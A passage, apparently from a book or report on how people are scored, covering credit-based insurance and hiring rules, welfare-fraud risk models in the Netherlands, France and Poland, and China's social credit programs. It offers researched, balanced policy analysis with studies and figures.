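Insurers relied on the principle of actuarial fairness, under which each customer should pay in proportion to their expected cost, regardless of why they are expensive to insure. State insurance law largely adopts this principle. Lawmakers also wanted to know whether the person was to blame, so they asked why low scores went with claims and why people had low scores.

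The industry explained the link between low credit scores and insurance claims by saying that irresponsible people neglect both their bills and their driving. Lawmakers who accepted this had few objections to higher premiums. Others argued that low income causes both low scores and more claims, because a minimum-wage worker can't afford a $500 repair and files a claim instead. In a 2010 hearing, Representative Al Green repeatedly asked whether the scores predicted accidents, as opposed to claims. One witness had seen no study showing that they did. The difference doesn't affect an insurer's costs, but if the scores predict only claims, a higher premium looks like a penalty for being poor rather than for driving badly.

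A model law by the National Council of Insurance Legislators, which 29 states have adopted in whole or in part, requires insurers to make exceptions for people whose credit suffered because of events such as serious illness, a death in the family, divorce, identity theft, involuntary job loss or military deployment. People choose some of these events, so lawmakers were also protecting choices they respected. The law likewise has insurers count several mortgage inquiries within 30 days as one, because comparing lenders is sensible. A Michigan legislator complained that the scores punished grandparents who had always paid cash.

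Kiviat calls this process de-commensuration, taking a single number apart to recover the differences it hides. A scoring model treats two people with the same missed payments alike, even if one lost a job and the other ignored the bills. The exceptions restore that difference for people who can document a recognized misfortune. They do much less for people whose records reflect long-term poverty or discrimination, which produce no single event to report. The model law's other main restriction, which forbids insurers to refuse people or raise rates *solely* because of credit, is also weak because an insurer nearly always has other information.

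By 2016 every state had some limit on the use of credit records in car or home insurance, but only four banned it. When Oregon voters seemed likely to approve a ban in 2006, insurers spent $5 million campaigning against it. Premiums have to cover total claims, so lowering some people's prices raises others'. Kiviat observes that lawmakers argued successfully that many people did not deserve high premiums, but never seriously argued that others did not deserve low ones.

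The public seems to reason similarly. For *Which Data Fairly Differentiate*, Kiviat asked a nationally representative sample how fair it was for car insurers and lenders to use various kinds of data, including credit scores, web browsing and changes of address. People drew strong moral distinctions between these kinds of data, even when told that the data predicted claims or defaults.

Regulators can't easily base rules on whether people are to blame for missed payments, because officials can't investigate the cause of each one and people disagree about which causes excuse it. Prediction alone is also a poor test, because almost any record of hardship will predict some other cost. A regulator could require a company to show that an input predicts the outcome, and separately ask whether people should be charged more or denied a job because of what the input measures.

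### Credit checks on job applicants

The evidence that credit records are predictive is much weaker in hiring than in insurance. Credit bureaus sell employers a version of the credit report without a score, and employers decide for themselves how to interpret it. In 2010, a TransUnion official told Oregon legislators that the company had no research linking credit reports to job performance or fraud. Dobbie and colleagues found that the people they studied who had been bankrupt kept their jobs about as often as other workers.

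Starting with Washington State in 2007, about a dozen states restricted employers' credit checks on job applicants, mostly with exemptions for certain jobs, such as those in finance. Supporters expected the bans to help people with damaged credit and Black applicants, who have lower scores on average. Three studies found more complicated results.

Ballance, Clifford and Shoag (2020), in *No More Credit Score*, found that employment rose by 2.3% to 3.3% in the neighborhoods with the lowest credit scores. But employers asked for more education and experience in job advertisements. On balance, people with middling to low scores, people under 22 and Black workers did relatively worse.

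In *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans*, Cortés, Glover and Tasci found that job openings in affected occupations fell by about 5.5% after a ban, compared with exempt occupations in the same county and with the same occupations nationwide. The decline was larger in counties where many people had poor credit. This suggests that some employers saw hiring as riskier without credit reports and advertised fewer jobs.

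Bartik and Nelson (2016), in *Credit Reports as Résumés*, studied individual job seekers and found that bans on employer credit checks reduced the rate at which Black job seekers found work by roughly 7% to 15%. Newly hired Black workers also became 3 percentage points more likely to leave or lose their jobs, which suggests that employers were matching workers to jobs less well. The results for white and Hispanic job seekers were less conclusive.

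Their explanation is that a credit report can help applicants whom employers would otherwise underrate. Suppose an employer hires anyone it rates at 60 or more, and assumes from résumés alone that Black applicants average 55 and white applicants 62. A clean credit report adds 8 points, so a Black applicant with one reaches 63 and gets the job. If credit reports are banned, the employer again assumes 55 and rejects the same person, while it hires a white applicant with a clean report either way. Using race like this is illegal, but enforcing that law is harder than banning credit reports.

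The three studies can all be right, because they measure different things. A ban can help people in neighborhoods with the worst credit while hurting Black applicants with good credit. The evidence is limited, since few states passed bans and many did so around the 2008 recession, when job markets were changing for other reasons. Washington's insurers had no quick substitute for credit records, but employers could fall back on education, experience and their own assumptions about race. Before banning an input to any score, a regulator therefore needs to know what companies will use instead.

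### The permissible-purpose rule and driving data

The main federal limit on using credit data in other settings is the Fair Credit Reporting Act's permissible-purpose rule, which lists the purposes for which companies may supply consumer reports. They include credit, insurance underwriting, employment, certain government benefits and licenses, and a legitimate business need in a transaction the consumer started, such as renting an apartment. An employer must also tell the applicant in writing that it may obtain a report, and get written permission.

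The Fair Credit Reporting Act's permissible-purpose rule stops a curious neighbor from buying someone's credit report, but it does not require proof that the report is relevant to a listed purpose. Congress put insurance and employment on the list in 1970, about two decades before insurers had a modern credit score to test. An insurer therefore does not have to show under this rule that late payments predict claims, though state insurance law may require it.

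The rule also covers only the supply of consumer reports. A company that collects data itself generally needs neither a permissible purpose to do so nor, under the act, a person's consent to pass the data to a reporting company. In 2024, for example, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that General Motors had shared details of customers' trips with LexisNexis, a reporting company that supplies insurers. One driver of a Chevrolet Bolt, whose premium had risen by 21%, asked LexisNexis for the file and received 258 pages, with records of hard braking and speeding across 640 trips.

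Underwriting is a permitted purpose under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so insurers could lawfully buy reports on people's driving. The act gave drivers the right to see and dispute their files, but only after the data had reached the reporting company. The FTC instead used its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. It alleged that General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar had used a misleading sign-up process for their Smart Driver feature, collected precise locations as often as every three seconds, and sold the data without adequate consent.

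The FTC's order, which became final in January 2026, bars General Motors from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting companies for five years. For 20 years, the company must also get customers' express consent before it collects or shares most such data, and must let them obtain and delete their data. The order binds only General Motors, so other car makers can still supply reporting companies unless another law or case stops them.

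Driving records are more relevant to car insurance than credit records are, on both tests lawmakers applied to insurance scores. They predict crashes more directly, and most people think reckless drivers should pay more. The drivers Jin and Vasserman studied knew their insurer was tracking them, and became safer. General Motors' customers could not respond that way if they did not know anyone was scoring them.

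## Scoring people who claim public benefits

Several European welfare agencies have scored claimants without telling them. Claimants have only one welfare office, so they can't go elsewhere the way a driver can look for another insurer when a premium rises.

Agencies have far more claimants than investigators, so they use scores mainly to choose whom to investigate and rarely to refuse benefits outright. Being investigated is itself a burden. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that officials in Amsterdam can request bank records, summon people to city hall and visit homes unannounced, and that payments may arrive late in the meantime. By the city's own figures, more than half of its investigations of applications find no wrongdoing.

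### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch state covers up to 96% of childcare costs for low-income families. It pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, which leaves room for fraud. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes a gang that brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, collected benefits in their names and sent them home with some cash.

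The Dutch tax authority, which runs the childcare benefit, began scoring applications in 2013. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how the model worked. Its developers compared past applications that officials had judged correct with ones judged incorrect, and gave points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority automatically approved applications with low scores. It suspended payments to people with the highest scores and sent their files to an official, who did not learn why the score was high.

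The official could then label a parent a fraudster, however small the error. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid. Poorer families owed more because they had received more. If a parent labeled a fraudster had to repay more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let them pay in installments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

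A lender loses money when it turns away a good customer. The Dutch tax authority had the opposite incentive, because it had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its new detection methods, including the model. It wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, the Pulitzer Center reports. The government resigned in January 2021, after promising each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000.

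It is unclear how much of this harm the model caused. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) blames the "all or nothing" repayment rule, action against whole groups of parents, and the automatic assumption of gross negligence. It also faults legislators for omitting a hardship clause and the courts for upholding the harsh approach until October 2019. The inquiry did not cover risk profiles. The repayment rule would have ruined a parent who had forgotten a signature even if the score had been perfectly accurate. Officials also used nationality outside the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

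The data protection authority concluded that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. In 2017 the tax authority had told the regulator that it did not select people for checks by nationality, and it did not correct that statement until 2019. The tax authority said it stopped using nationality data in the model in October 2018, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The regulator fined it €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons pointed out that the fine goes back into the government budget that funds the tax authority, so it deters less than a fine on a private lender would.

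### The SyRI judgment

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a Dutch government system that combined records from different agencies to find likely fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how it worked. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including debts, fines, education, pensions and health insurance. A model gave points for each risk indicator, and inspectors looked more closely at anyone whose total reached a cutoff. They could then issue a risk report marking the person as worth investigating.

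The state told the court that an indicator earned more points if it was less likely to occur. This method can give points to indicators that are useless for detecting fraud. Suppose that 1% of honest people and 1% of fraudsters rent several garages, one of the government's examples of a warning sign. The weight of evidence used in credit scoring would give this indicator ln(1/1), or zero, because it is equally common in both groups.

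The government announced each SyRI project in its official gazette but did not have to tell people that it had used their data or issued a risk report about them. It kept the model secret, even from the court, arguing, as credit bureaus do, that people would otherwise adjust their behavior.

The court accepted that fraud was a serious problem. The state estimated welfare fraud alone at €500 million to €1 billion. The court also rejected the argument that the government had to prove in advance that SyRI worked. But it found that the law violated the right to private life, because nobody could check how the system chose people. The government had used SyRI only in poorer "problem" districts, and the court saw a risk that the model would link fraud with low income or an immigrant background. It did not find that SyRI discriminated or scored people badly, because it could not test for either.

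The court left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The later SCHUFA ruling strengthens the case that such a report is one, at least where officials draw strongly on it.

### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021 Rotterdam used machine learning to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code, and also its training data because of a mistake by the city. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighborhood, Dutch language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The model predicted whether an investigation would find any irregularity, whether deliberate fraud or an unreported change in someone's living situation.

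To measure an input's effect, the journalists changed it for everyone in copies of the data and scored each copy. The same people were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. A migrant mother's profile was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man's to be flagged. Age had the largest influence of any input, and young people got higher scores. Yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

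Braun and colleagues did not know which people had broken the rules, so they could not tell whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others. The city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better than picking people at random.

Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* says that Rotterdam investigated thousands of people with high scores and ended the benefits of hundreds. External auditors found that people had no way to tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city's code included a bias test that the city never used. Rotterdam says it stopped using the model in 2021 after other internal checks found bias that the city couldn't remove. It now acknowledges that language skills were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background.

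### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model meant to flag fewer welfare applications than caseworkers did and find errors in more of them. It used 15 inputs, such as assets and past benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality, age and postal code. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and set the cutoff for flagging at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation.

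Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first version's results by nationality.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged people with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

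The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures and Dutch applicants worse on the other. The figures imply that investigators had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports explains that when groups differ like this, narrowing the gap on one measure widens it on another. The difference between the two percentages may also reflect investigators' prejudices, which no adjustment to the model can reveal.

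The city wanted pointless investigations to fall evenly across groups, so it chose to equalize the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It retrained the model with less weight on non-Western applicants whom investigators had judged worth investigating and more on those they had cleared, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. In the city's tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

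In 2023 the city ran almost 1,600 real applications through the model. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding problems. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cutoff was too low, because over half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cutoff could have reduced investigations, but the low cutoff does not explain why the bias reversed. With so few applications, some of the reversal may have been due to chance.

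Amsterdam ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €535,000 on a project it had expected would save €2.4 million a year. Its staff wanted another 12 months of testing, but the official in charge decided that the bias would be too hard to justify. The city went back to using caseworkers, although its own tests had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others.

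An advisory council that included benefit recipients had opposed the project from the start, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Better procedures might not have persuaded the council. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports a study in which a right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions.

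### France and Poland

France's family benefit agency, CNAF, scores households on how likely it is to have overpaid them. A low or unstable income raises the score. People with frequently changing incomes have more to report, and so more chances to make an honest mistake. CNAF told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. Campaigners have taken the agency to court, claiming that the model discriminates against people with low incomes or disabilities.

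Poland used a score to ration help for unemployed people. From 2014, job centers asked them 24 questions, and software sorted them into three profiles by how far they seemed from finding work. People in the third profile could get very little help. They learned their profile but not how the software had calculated it, and had no formal right to appeal. A low level of help could also make the prediction come true, since people without help may stay unemployed longer. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, had to define the data involved, and the government dropped the system the next year.

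### How public scoring differs from credit scoring

A lender knows whether each borrower repaid, but the Dutch agencies trained their models on the results of earlier investigations, which officials had often opened on suspicion. Rotterdam's training data included anonymous tips and investigations of particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighborhood. If officials search one group harder, they find more errors there, and the model learns to give that group higher risk scores. Like refused borrowers, people who were never checked leave no data, so fraud in unsuspected groups stays hidden.

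The table compares the Dutch systems with the five protections in US credit law.

| Protection for credit applicants | Position of Dutch benefit claimants |
|---|---|
| Limits on purpose | The SyRI law stated its purposes clearly enough for the court |
| Accuracy and disputes | Parents often couldn't find out what the tax authority thought was wrong |
| Reasons for the decision | Officials who reviewed childcare claims did not know the reasons for the score |
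| Forbidden grounds | The childcare model used citizenship for about five years |
| Expiry | SyRI risk reports expired after two years, much sooner than most US credit records |

The lack of reasons probably mattered most, because a parent who knew a signature was missing could have supplied it. European data protection law applied to these agencies, but enforcement came years after the harm. The EU AI Act now treats AI used to grant, cut or reclaim essential benefits mainly as a high-risk system rather than as banned social scoring. In 2024, the Dutch regulator warned that government agencies still widely used "ill-considered" algorithms that discriminated, according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

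### Targeted and random checks

Agencies have a reasonable case for choosing which claimants to check. Public support for benefits depends partly on preventing fraud, and checking everyone is intrusive. Until 2007, for example, Amsterdam visited every welfare applicant at home. Rotterdam also says that finding an error early leaves the claimant with less to repay.

Random checks treat everyone alike but waste more effort than checks targeted by an accurate model. When Rotterdam picked benefit claimants at random, it found irregularities in about 21% of cases. If its model did 50% better than random selection, the city would have found them in about 32%.

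| Method | Investigations | Irregularities found | People investigated for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1,000 | 315 | 685 |
| Random choice | 1,500 | 315 | 1,185 |

On these figures, the model would spare 500 people a pointless investigation. But the 685 would come disproportionately from groups the model scores highly, such as people with poor Dutch, and the same people could be investigated year after year. Random checks are also the only way to learn how common errors are, so an agency that uses a model still needs some.

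The balance also depends on what an investigation does to people. If an agency keeps paying while it checks and lets people correct honest mistakes, a wrong flag causes them some worry and lost time, but under the childcare rules they could lose their home. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry found that stricter fraud laws led agencies to punish innocent errors, while digitization and budget cuts left people with less help to fill in forms, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024).

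Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it. A mistake by that system might do no more than make someone read an unnecessary letter.

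## What China's social credit pilots did

Chinese authorities have been much more public than the Dutch agencies that scored benefit claimants in secret. Courts publish the names of people who ignore judgments, and officials in one city have marked villagers' points on notice boards with stars and flags. China has no national score for individuals, although foreign commentators often describe all of this as one system that gives every citizen a number. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that the original plan did not include such a score.

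Confusion about China's "social credit system" comes partly from the name. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to build the system by 2020. Courts, ministries, cities and technology companies then ran separate programs under that name.

| Program | Who runs it | Whom it covers | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of judgment defaulters | Courts | People and companies that have not obeyed a court judgment | Bans on flights, fast trains and luxury hotels |
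| Company compliance files | Government agencies | Every legal entity | Stricter or lighter supervision, effects on licenses and tenders |
| City point schemes | Some city governments | Residents, now mostly volunteers | Small benefits, and penalties in some early schemes |
| Private scores | Technology companies | Customers who sign up | Cheaper loans, waived deposits |

### Courts, companies and apps

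The courts' list affects individuals most. It names people and companies that have failed to comply with a court judgment, such as an order to repay a debt. The South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China's social credit system*, reported from eastern China in early 2019, says that people on the list can't fly, take high-speed trains, stay in luxury hotels or send their children to expensive private schools. By the end of 2018, the authorities had blocked them from buying 17 million air tickets and 5.4 million high-speed rail tickets. Popular stories that Beijing universities turned students away because their parents were on the list are false.

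The company files hold inspection results, fines and other official records from at least 44 state agencies, according to USCC (2020), a report for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. In Beijing, a company with a clean file can use a single report covering 45 sectors in place of multiple compliance certificates, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Expands Scope of Specialized Credit Reports* (2025). Officials also use the files to help small firms borrow. A farm business with little property and few bank records may still have years of clean dealings with regulators, so the files serve as a form of alternative data. In April 2026 the central government announced unified rules for evaluating companies' credit, partly to help small firms borrow, according to Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026).

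Sesame Credit is the closest of the four to an ordinary credit score. This private program, run by Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, rates customers on their online behavior and credit history. Good Authority's *What do people in China think about 'social credit' monitoring?* (2019), by the political scientist Genia Kostka, compares it to a voluntary loyalty scheme. High scorers could get low-interest loans, easier access to shared bikes and faster visa applications for Luxembourg and Singapore.

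By 2018, 43 city governments had social credit pilots, but most of these only helped agencies share data. In a 2024 study, Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas count 19 cities, out of about 330, that collected data on residents' behavior and used it to both reward and punish them. SCCEI, a Stanford research center, summarizes the study in *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*. Other cities made their scores optional. Digital Asia Hub describes the scores in Xiamen and Fuzhou, which run from 0 to 1,000. A Fuzhou resident who signs up starts with 500 points and earns the rest from their own record.

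### Rongcheng's points

Rongcheng, a small city in Shandong province, ran the best-known scheme. It was mandatory for every adult resident, including migrant workers. Each person started with 1,000 points and could gain or lose points in more than 200 ways. People gained points for volunteering, giving blood, reporting counterfeit goods or bringing investment to the city. They lost points for evading tax or breaking traffic rules, family planning policies or contracts.

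Each resident's total determined their grade, from AAA to D. According to the South China Morning Post, residents with AAA got free medical check-ups, 30 cubic meters of free water a year, 300 yuan (about $45) off their heating bills and better terms on bank loans. Those with D lost access to government subsidies, could not apply for government jobs or bid for government contracts, and faced limits on loans.

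The newspaper's examples show how officials scored particular acts. The first three come from a village in Rongcheng, and the last three from the city's 2018 rules on petitioners, people who appeal to higher authorities after local officials have failed them.

| Act | Effect on points |
|---|---|
| Spending eight hours installing a basketball hoop | +2 |
| Having a son in the army in Tibet | +10 |
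| Giving the village a television worth 3,000 yuan | +30 |
| Complaining repeatedly online "in spite" | −10 each time |
| Petitioning near a major official meeting | −50 |
| Petitioning in a "sensitive area" of Beijing | Straight to D |

The donated television earned one point for every 100 yuan of its value, so a gift of 200 yuan earned as many points as a day's work. A villager with savings could therefore gain points much more easily than one without.

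A credit scorecard also adds and subtracts points, but its developer derives them from data on who repaid, while Rongcheng's officials chose the point values themselves. Rongcheng's totals don't predict any particular outcome, so researchers can't test their accuracy as they can with a credit score. Volunteering just to earn points also isn't gaming in the usual sense, because officials wanted more volunteering.

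The scheme used little technology. Yang Qiuyun, one of ten residents who gathered the information in the village, recorded good deeds with pen and paper and added up the points each month on an old calculator. She complained that she had no time left to farm. High scorers got extra rice, cooking oil and cash. Nobody in the village lost a point for bad behavior in the scheme's first year.

In the city center, few people the newspaper met had heard of their score, although the government had spent seven years promoting it. Those who knew about it worked for the state. A senior employee at the city hospital had started to drive more carefully, and said that permanent jobs at public institutions required a grade of at least A. A record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) quotes an entrepreneur named Chen, who said that drivers now always stopped at crosswalks, at first from fear of losing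 points and later from habit. Neither account separates the effect of the points from that of ordinary traffic fines.

The scheme was much harsher for a petitioner named Gao, who had sent more than 1,000 online letters about a medical dispute involving Gao's mother. The city counted 95 of them in the three weeks after the new rule took effect, deducted 950 points and lowered Gao's grade to D. If the city credited labor at the village rate, earning back 950 points would take 3,800 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work.

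### A scheme with 389 rules

Liu and Rona-Tas studied a similar scheme in a city of one million, which they call "Meritown" to protect its identity. They analyzed its 2019 scoring regulation and 45 other policy documents, observed three communities and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials. The regulation had 124 rules that rewarded people and 265 that punished them.

Two-thirds of the punishable acts were already offenses under existing laws and regulations. The rest extended the city's authority into matters the law did not cover. A company head lost 50 points for bankruptcy, and a public school teacher lost 20 for working as a private tutor. During the pandemic, the city quickly added a 10-point penalty for not wearing a mask and a 100-point reward for helping with disease control.

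Another 71 offenses lowered a person's grade immediately, whatever their total score. A quarter of these were political, the largest category, and two-thirds of the political offenses, about 12, were for petitioning the government, which is legal. Residents could appeal their scores online, but an appeal against one of these penalties could at most show that the resident had not petitioned.

The scheme's design also favored some groups. It aimed 28% of its penalties but only 6% of its reward opportunities at rural residents, compared with 12% and 48% at urban residents. Government employees had the most ways to earn points but also faced the closest scrutiny, including penalties for playing cards at work. From 2020, they had to earn points by volunteering every year to stay eligible for promotion.

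Unequal access can also arise from how officials run a scheme. *Moral Digital Governance on the Ground*, a study presented in August 2026, examines another northern city under the pseudonym "Longshan", using 2.36 million participation records from 2019 to 2023, 135 interviews and ten months of observation. Scores there were meant to measure public spirit, but they partly depended on whom a person knew. The most active and highest-scoring group were *dama*, older women with free time and good connections to the people who ran the activities. Sanitation and maintenance workers, some of them retired, also had time and had taken part repeatedly, but their scores stayed near zero, mainly because they lacked those connections.

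### Buying awards

Personal connections matter more when points are worth more. China's household registration, or *hukou*, gives people access to local public services, and several of the largest cities use points to decide which migrants can register. These schemes are separate from the social credit system, but they are a clearer case of rationing because far more people want to register in these cities than the cities will accept.

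Some pilots gave points for awards from government or other public bodies. A black market reportedly followed, in which intermediaries arranged for these bodies to issue awards to people who paid a fee. Applicants also forged records. The purchased awards were genuine, like the strangers' credit card accounts that some American borrowers pay to join, but they no longer showed what the score's designers had assumed.

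There are no comparable reports of corruption from Rongcheng, where the top grade brought a heating discount and some free water. This suggests that small rewards protect a scheme from corruption, though they also give residents little reason to care about the scheme.

### Limits set by the central government

The central government did not adopt city scores as a national model. In guidance issued in December 2020, the State Council told agencies to record and punish "untrustworthy" conduct only where laws, regulations or central policy documents allowed it. To enforce this, it ordered two national lists, one of the data that agencies may treat as public credit information and one of the sanctions they may apply.

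In March 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, and the central bank published editions of the lists of permitted data and sanctions in the NDRC's *关于印发《全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025年版）》和《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）》的通知* (2025). The notice was valid for two years, but the government had issued new versions of the lists by April 2026. They permit 13 categories of data, such as registration details and court judgments, and 14 sanctions, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026).

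The US Fair Credit Reporting Act lists the purposes for which companies may use a report but puts few limits on what goes into it. The Chinese lists restrict both the data and the penalties. They also make it easier to see when a city has exceeded them, because anyone can compare a local penalty with the national list.

The lists have two weaknesses. First, a penalty can be lawful and still punish conduct that ought to be free. Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, argued in a blog post quoted by the South China Morning Post that enforcing unjust laws, such as limits on speech or religion, through blacklists makes the injustice worse. Second, the sanctions list covers only punishments, so a city can still treat people with lower scores worse by giving high scorers free services and calling them rewards.

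In March 2025 the Communist Party and the State Council issued a broader policy calling for unified rules for public institutions, companies, social organizations and individuals, according to China Briefing's *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*. The NDRC acknowledged that rules were inconsistent and promised to guard against excessive data collection, China Daily reported. ChoZan's *China's Social Credit System in 2025* adds that agencies must tell people before penalizing them, offer a way to appeal and keep penalties proportionate to the offense. These requirements resemble the notice and dispute rights in US credit law, but there is no good evidence yet on how well local agencies follow them.

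Cities continue to write their own rules within these limits. Chaoyang, in Liaoning province, adopted a regulation in June 2026, and the province approved it in July. Chaoyang Municipal People's Congress' *朝阳市社会信用条例* (2026) defines social credit as acting honestly and meeting legal and contractual duties. That is narrower than Rongcheng's list of good deeds, although "honestly" leaves officials some discretion.

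### Repairing a record

A negative item in an American credit file disappears after a fixed time, whether or not the person has paid. China relies more on repair, which requires the person to correct the problem first. The national repair rules, reproduced in Yuzhong District Development and Reform Commission's *重庆市渝中区发展和改革委员会关于转发《信用修复管理办法》的通知* (2026), took effect on April 1, 2026. They give people and companies a right to repair unless a law, regulation or central policy document rules it out. Once a person or company has corrected the misconduct and met their obligations, agencies must stop publishing, sharing and using the record, update any rating based on it and lift the sanctions.

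Repair can be a better incentive than expiry because people can shorten the penalty themselves, but it doesn't help those who can't afford to pay what they owe. In the first half of 2025 the courts added 1.033 million entries to their list, while about 1.1 million people and companies left it through credit repair, according to GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2025). So the list isn't permanent for most people, but the figures don't show how many of those still on it can't pay.

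The People's Bank of China, which keeps ordinary borrowing records in a separate database, has also tried a one-time repair of those records. Its *中国人民银行关于实施一次性信用修复政策有关安排的通知* (2025) covers late payments of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) each, dating from 2020 to 2025. If the borrower had paid in full by March 31, 2026, the database stopped showing the late payment, with no application needed.

Late payments normally stay visible for five years after the debt is repaid. He (2025), in *央行发布一次性信用修复政策 个人“免申即享”*, reports that the central bank would change the repayment status to normal and the overdue amount to zero. Lenders can no longer tell these borrowers from people who never paid late. Chile's 2012 deletion of default records had the same drawback and raised prices for people with clean records. China's version should do less damage because borrowers had to clear their debts first, while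 Chile hid defaults that were still unpaid.

### What the published lists contained

Before the central limits, provinces largely decided what to publish. *Blacklists and Redlists in the Chinese Social Credit System* (Engelmann, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined the official websites of 30 of China's 31 provincial-level governments from June to December 2019, leaving out Chongqing because its site never responded. The study found 273 blacklists of people and companies that had broken rules and 154 redlists of those that had behaved well. Shanxi had 35 blacklists, while five provinces had only one each.

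The courts' blacklist of judgment defaulters was the only list that appeared on every site. The next most common blacklist, for unpaid taxes, appeared in 12 provinces. Most other blacklists also concerned laws or industry rules. Redlists were more varied and sometimes moral or political. Tianjin had a list titled "Tianjin Good Man", and Tibet had one that praised good political ideology.

The researchers found no numerical scores on any of the sites, no ranking of offenders and little sign of AI. They also recorded the information disclosed in entries on the courts' list in the 28 provinces that had published any.

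| Information in the entries | Provinces, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Some reason for the listing | 24 |
| The source of the record | 23 |
| Whether the person had since complied | 12 |
| When the entry would be removed | 6 |

Most people on the list could find out why they were there, which many Dutch parents could not do. Far fewer could find out when their listing would end. Only eight of the 30 sites had a standard button for contesting a record. Engelmann and colleagues could not take random samples because many sites showed only a few entries or blocked automated searches, so the table shows what each site displayed, not how often each kind of entry occurred.

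The researchers returned in early 2020 and found that blacklists could spread fast. Of the 25 sites they could reach, 15 had new lists for coronavirus-related offenses, such as breaking quarantine or selling fake protective goods. One entry reported that a pharmacy in Henan had been fined 80,000 yuan for raising the price of masks and that its owners had publicly apologized.

### Approval and its limits

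MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* presents the best-known opinion survey, which Kostka published in full in 2019. From February to April 2018, the survey covered 2,209 people chosen to match China's internet users aged 14 to 65 by age, gender and region. Of these, 80% approved of social credit systems, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. Support was highest among older, richer, better-educated and urban people.

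Respondents may have been afraid to criticize a government program. Kostka acknowledges this but notes that half of them strongly approved, and that interviews gave a similar picture. The interviews are only partly reassuring, because people may be as cautious with an interviewer as with a questionnaire. Kostka (2023) argues in *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* that such studies had overlooked a small but significant group of doubters.

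It is also unclear what people were approving. More than 80% of respondents used a commercial scheme, most often Sesame Credit, which mainly gave them benefits. While 43% lived in a place with a government pilot, only 11% of those knew they were part of one. The survey is therefore much better evidence about private loyalty schemes than about Rongcheng's penalties.

The same survey covered whether social credit had changed people's behavior, which Kostka also studied with Lukas Antoine. In Good Authority, Kostka reports changes in only a few areas, such as mobile payments, online shopping and obeying traffic rules. These changes are self-reported, and shoppers were also moving to mobile payments for many other reasons, so the survey can't show how much of the change was due to scores.

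SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System* describes an experiment by Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao on public approval of social credit. In 2019 they randomly divided 750 students at three elite universities into four groups. One group read about social credit as a way to keep order, for example by punishing a drunk driver. Another read about its use against someone who had criticized the government. A third read both descriptions, and the fourth read neither.

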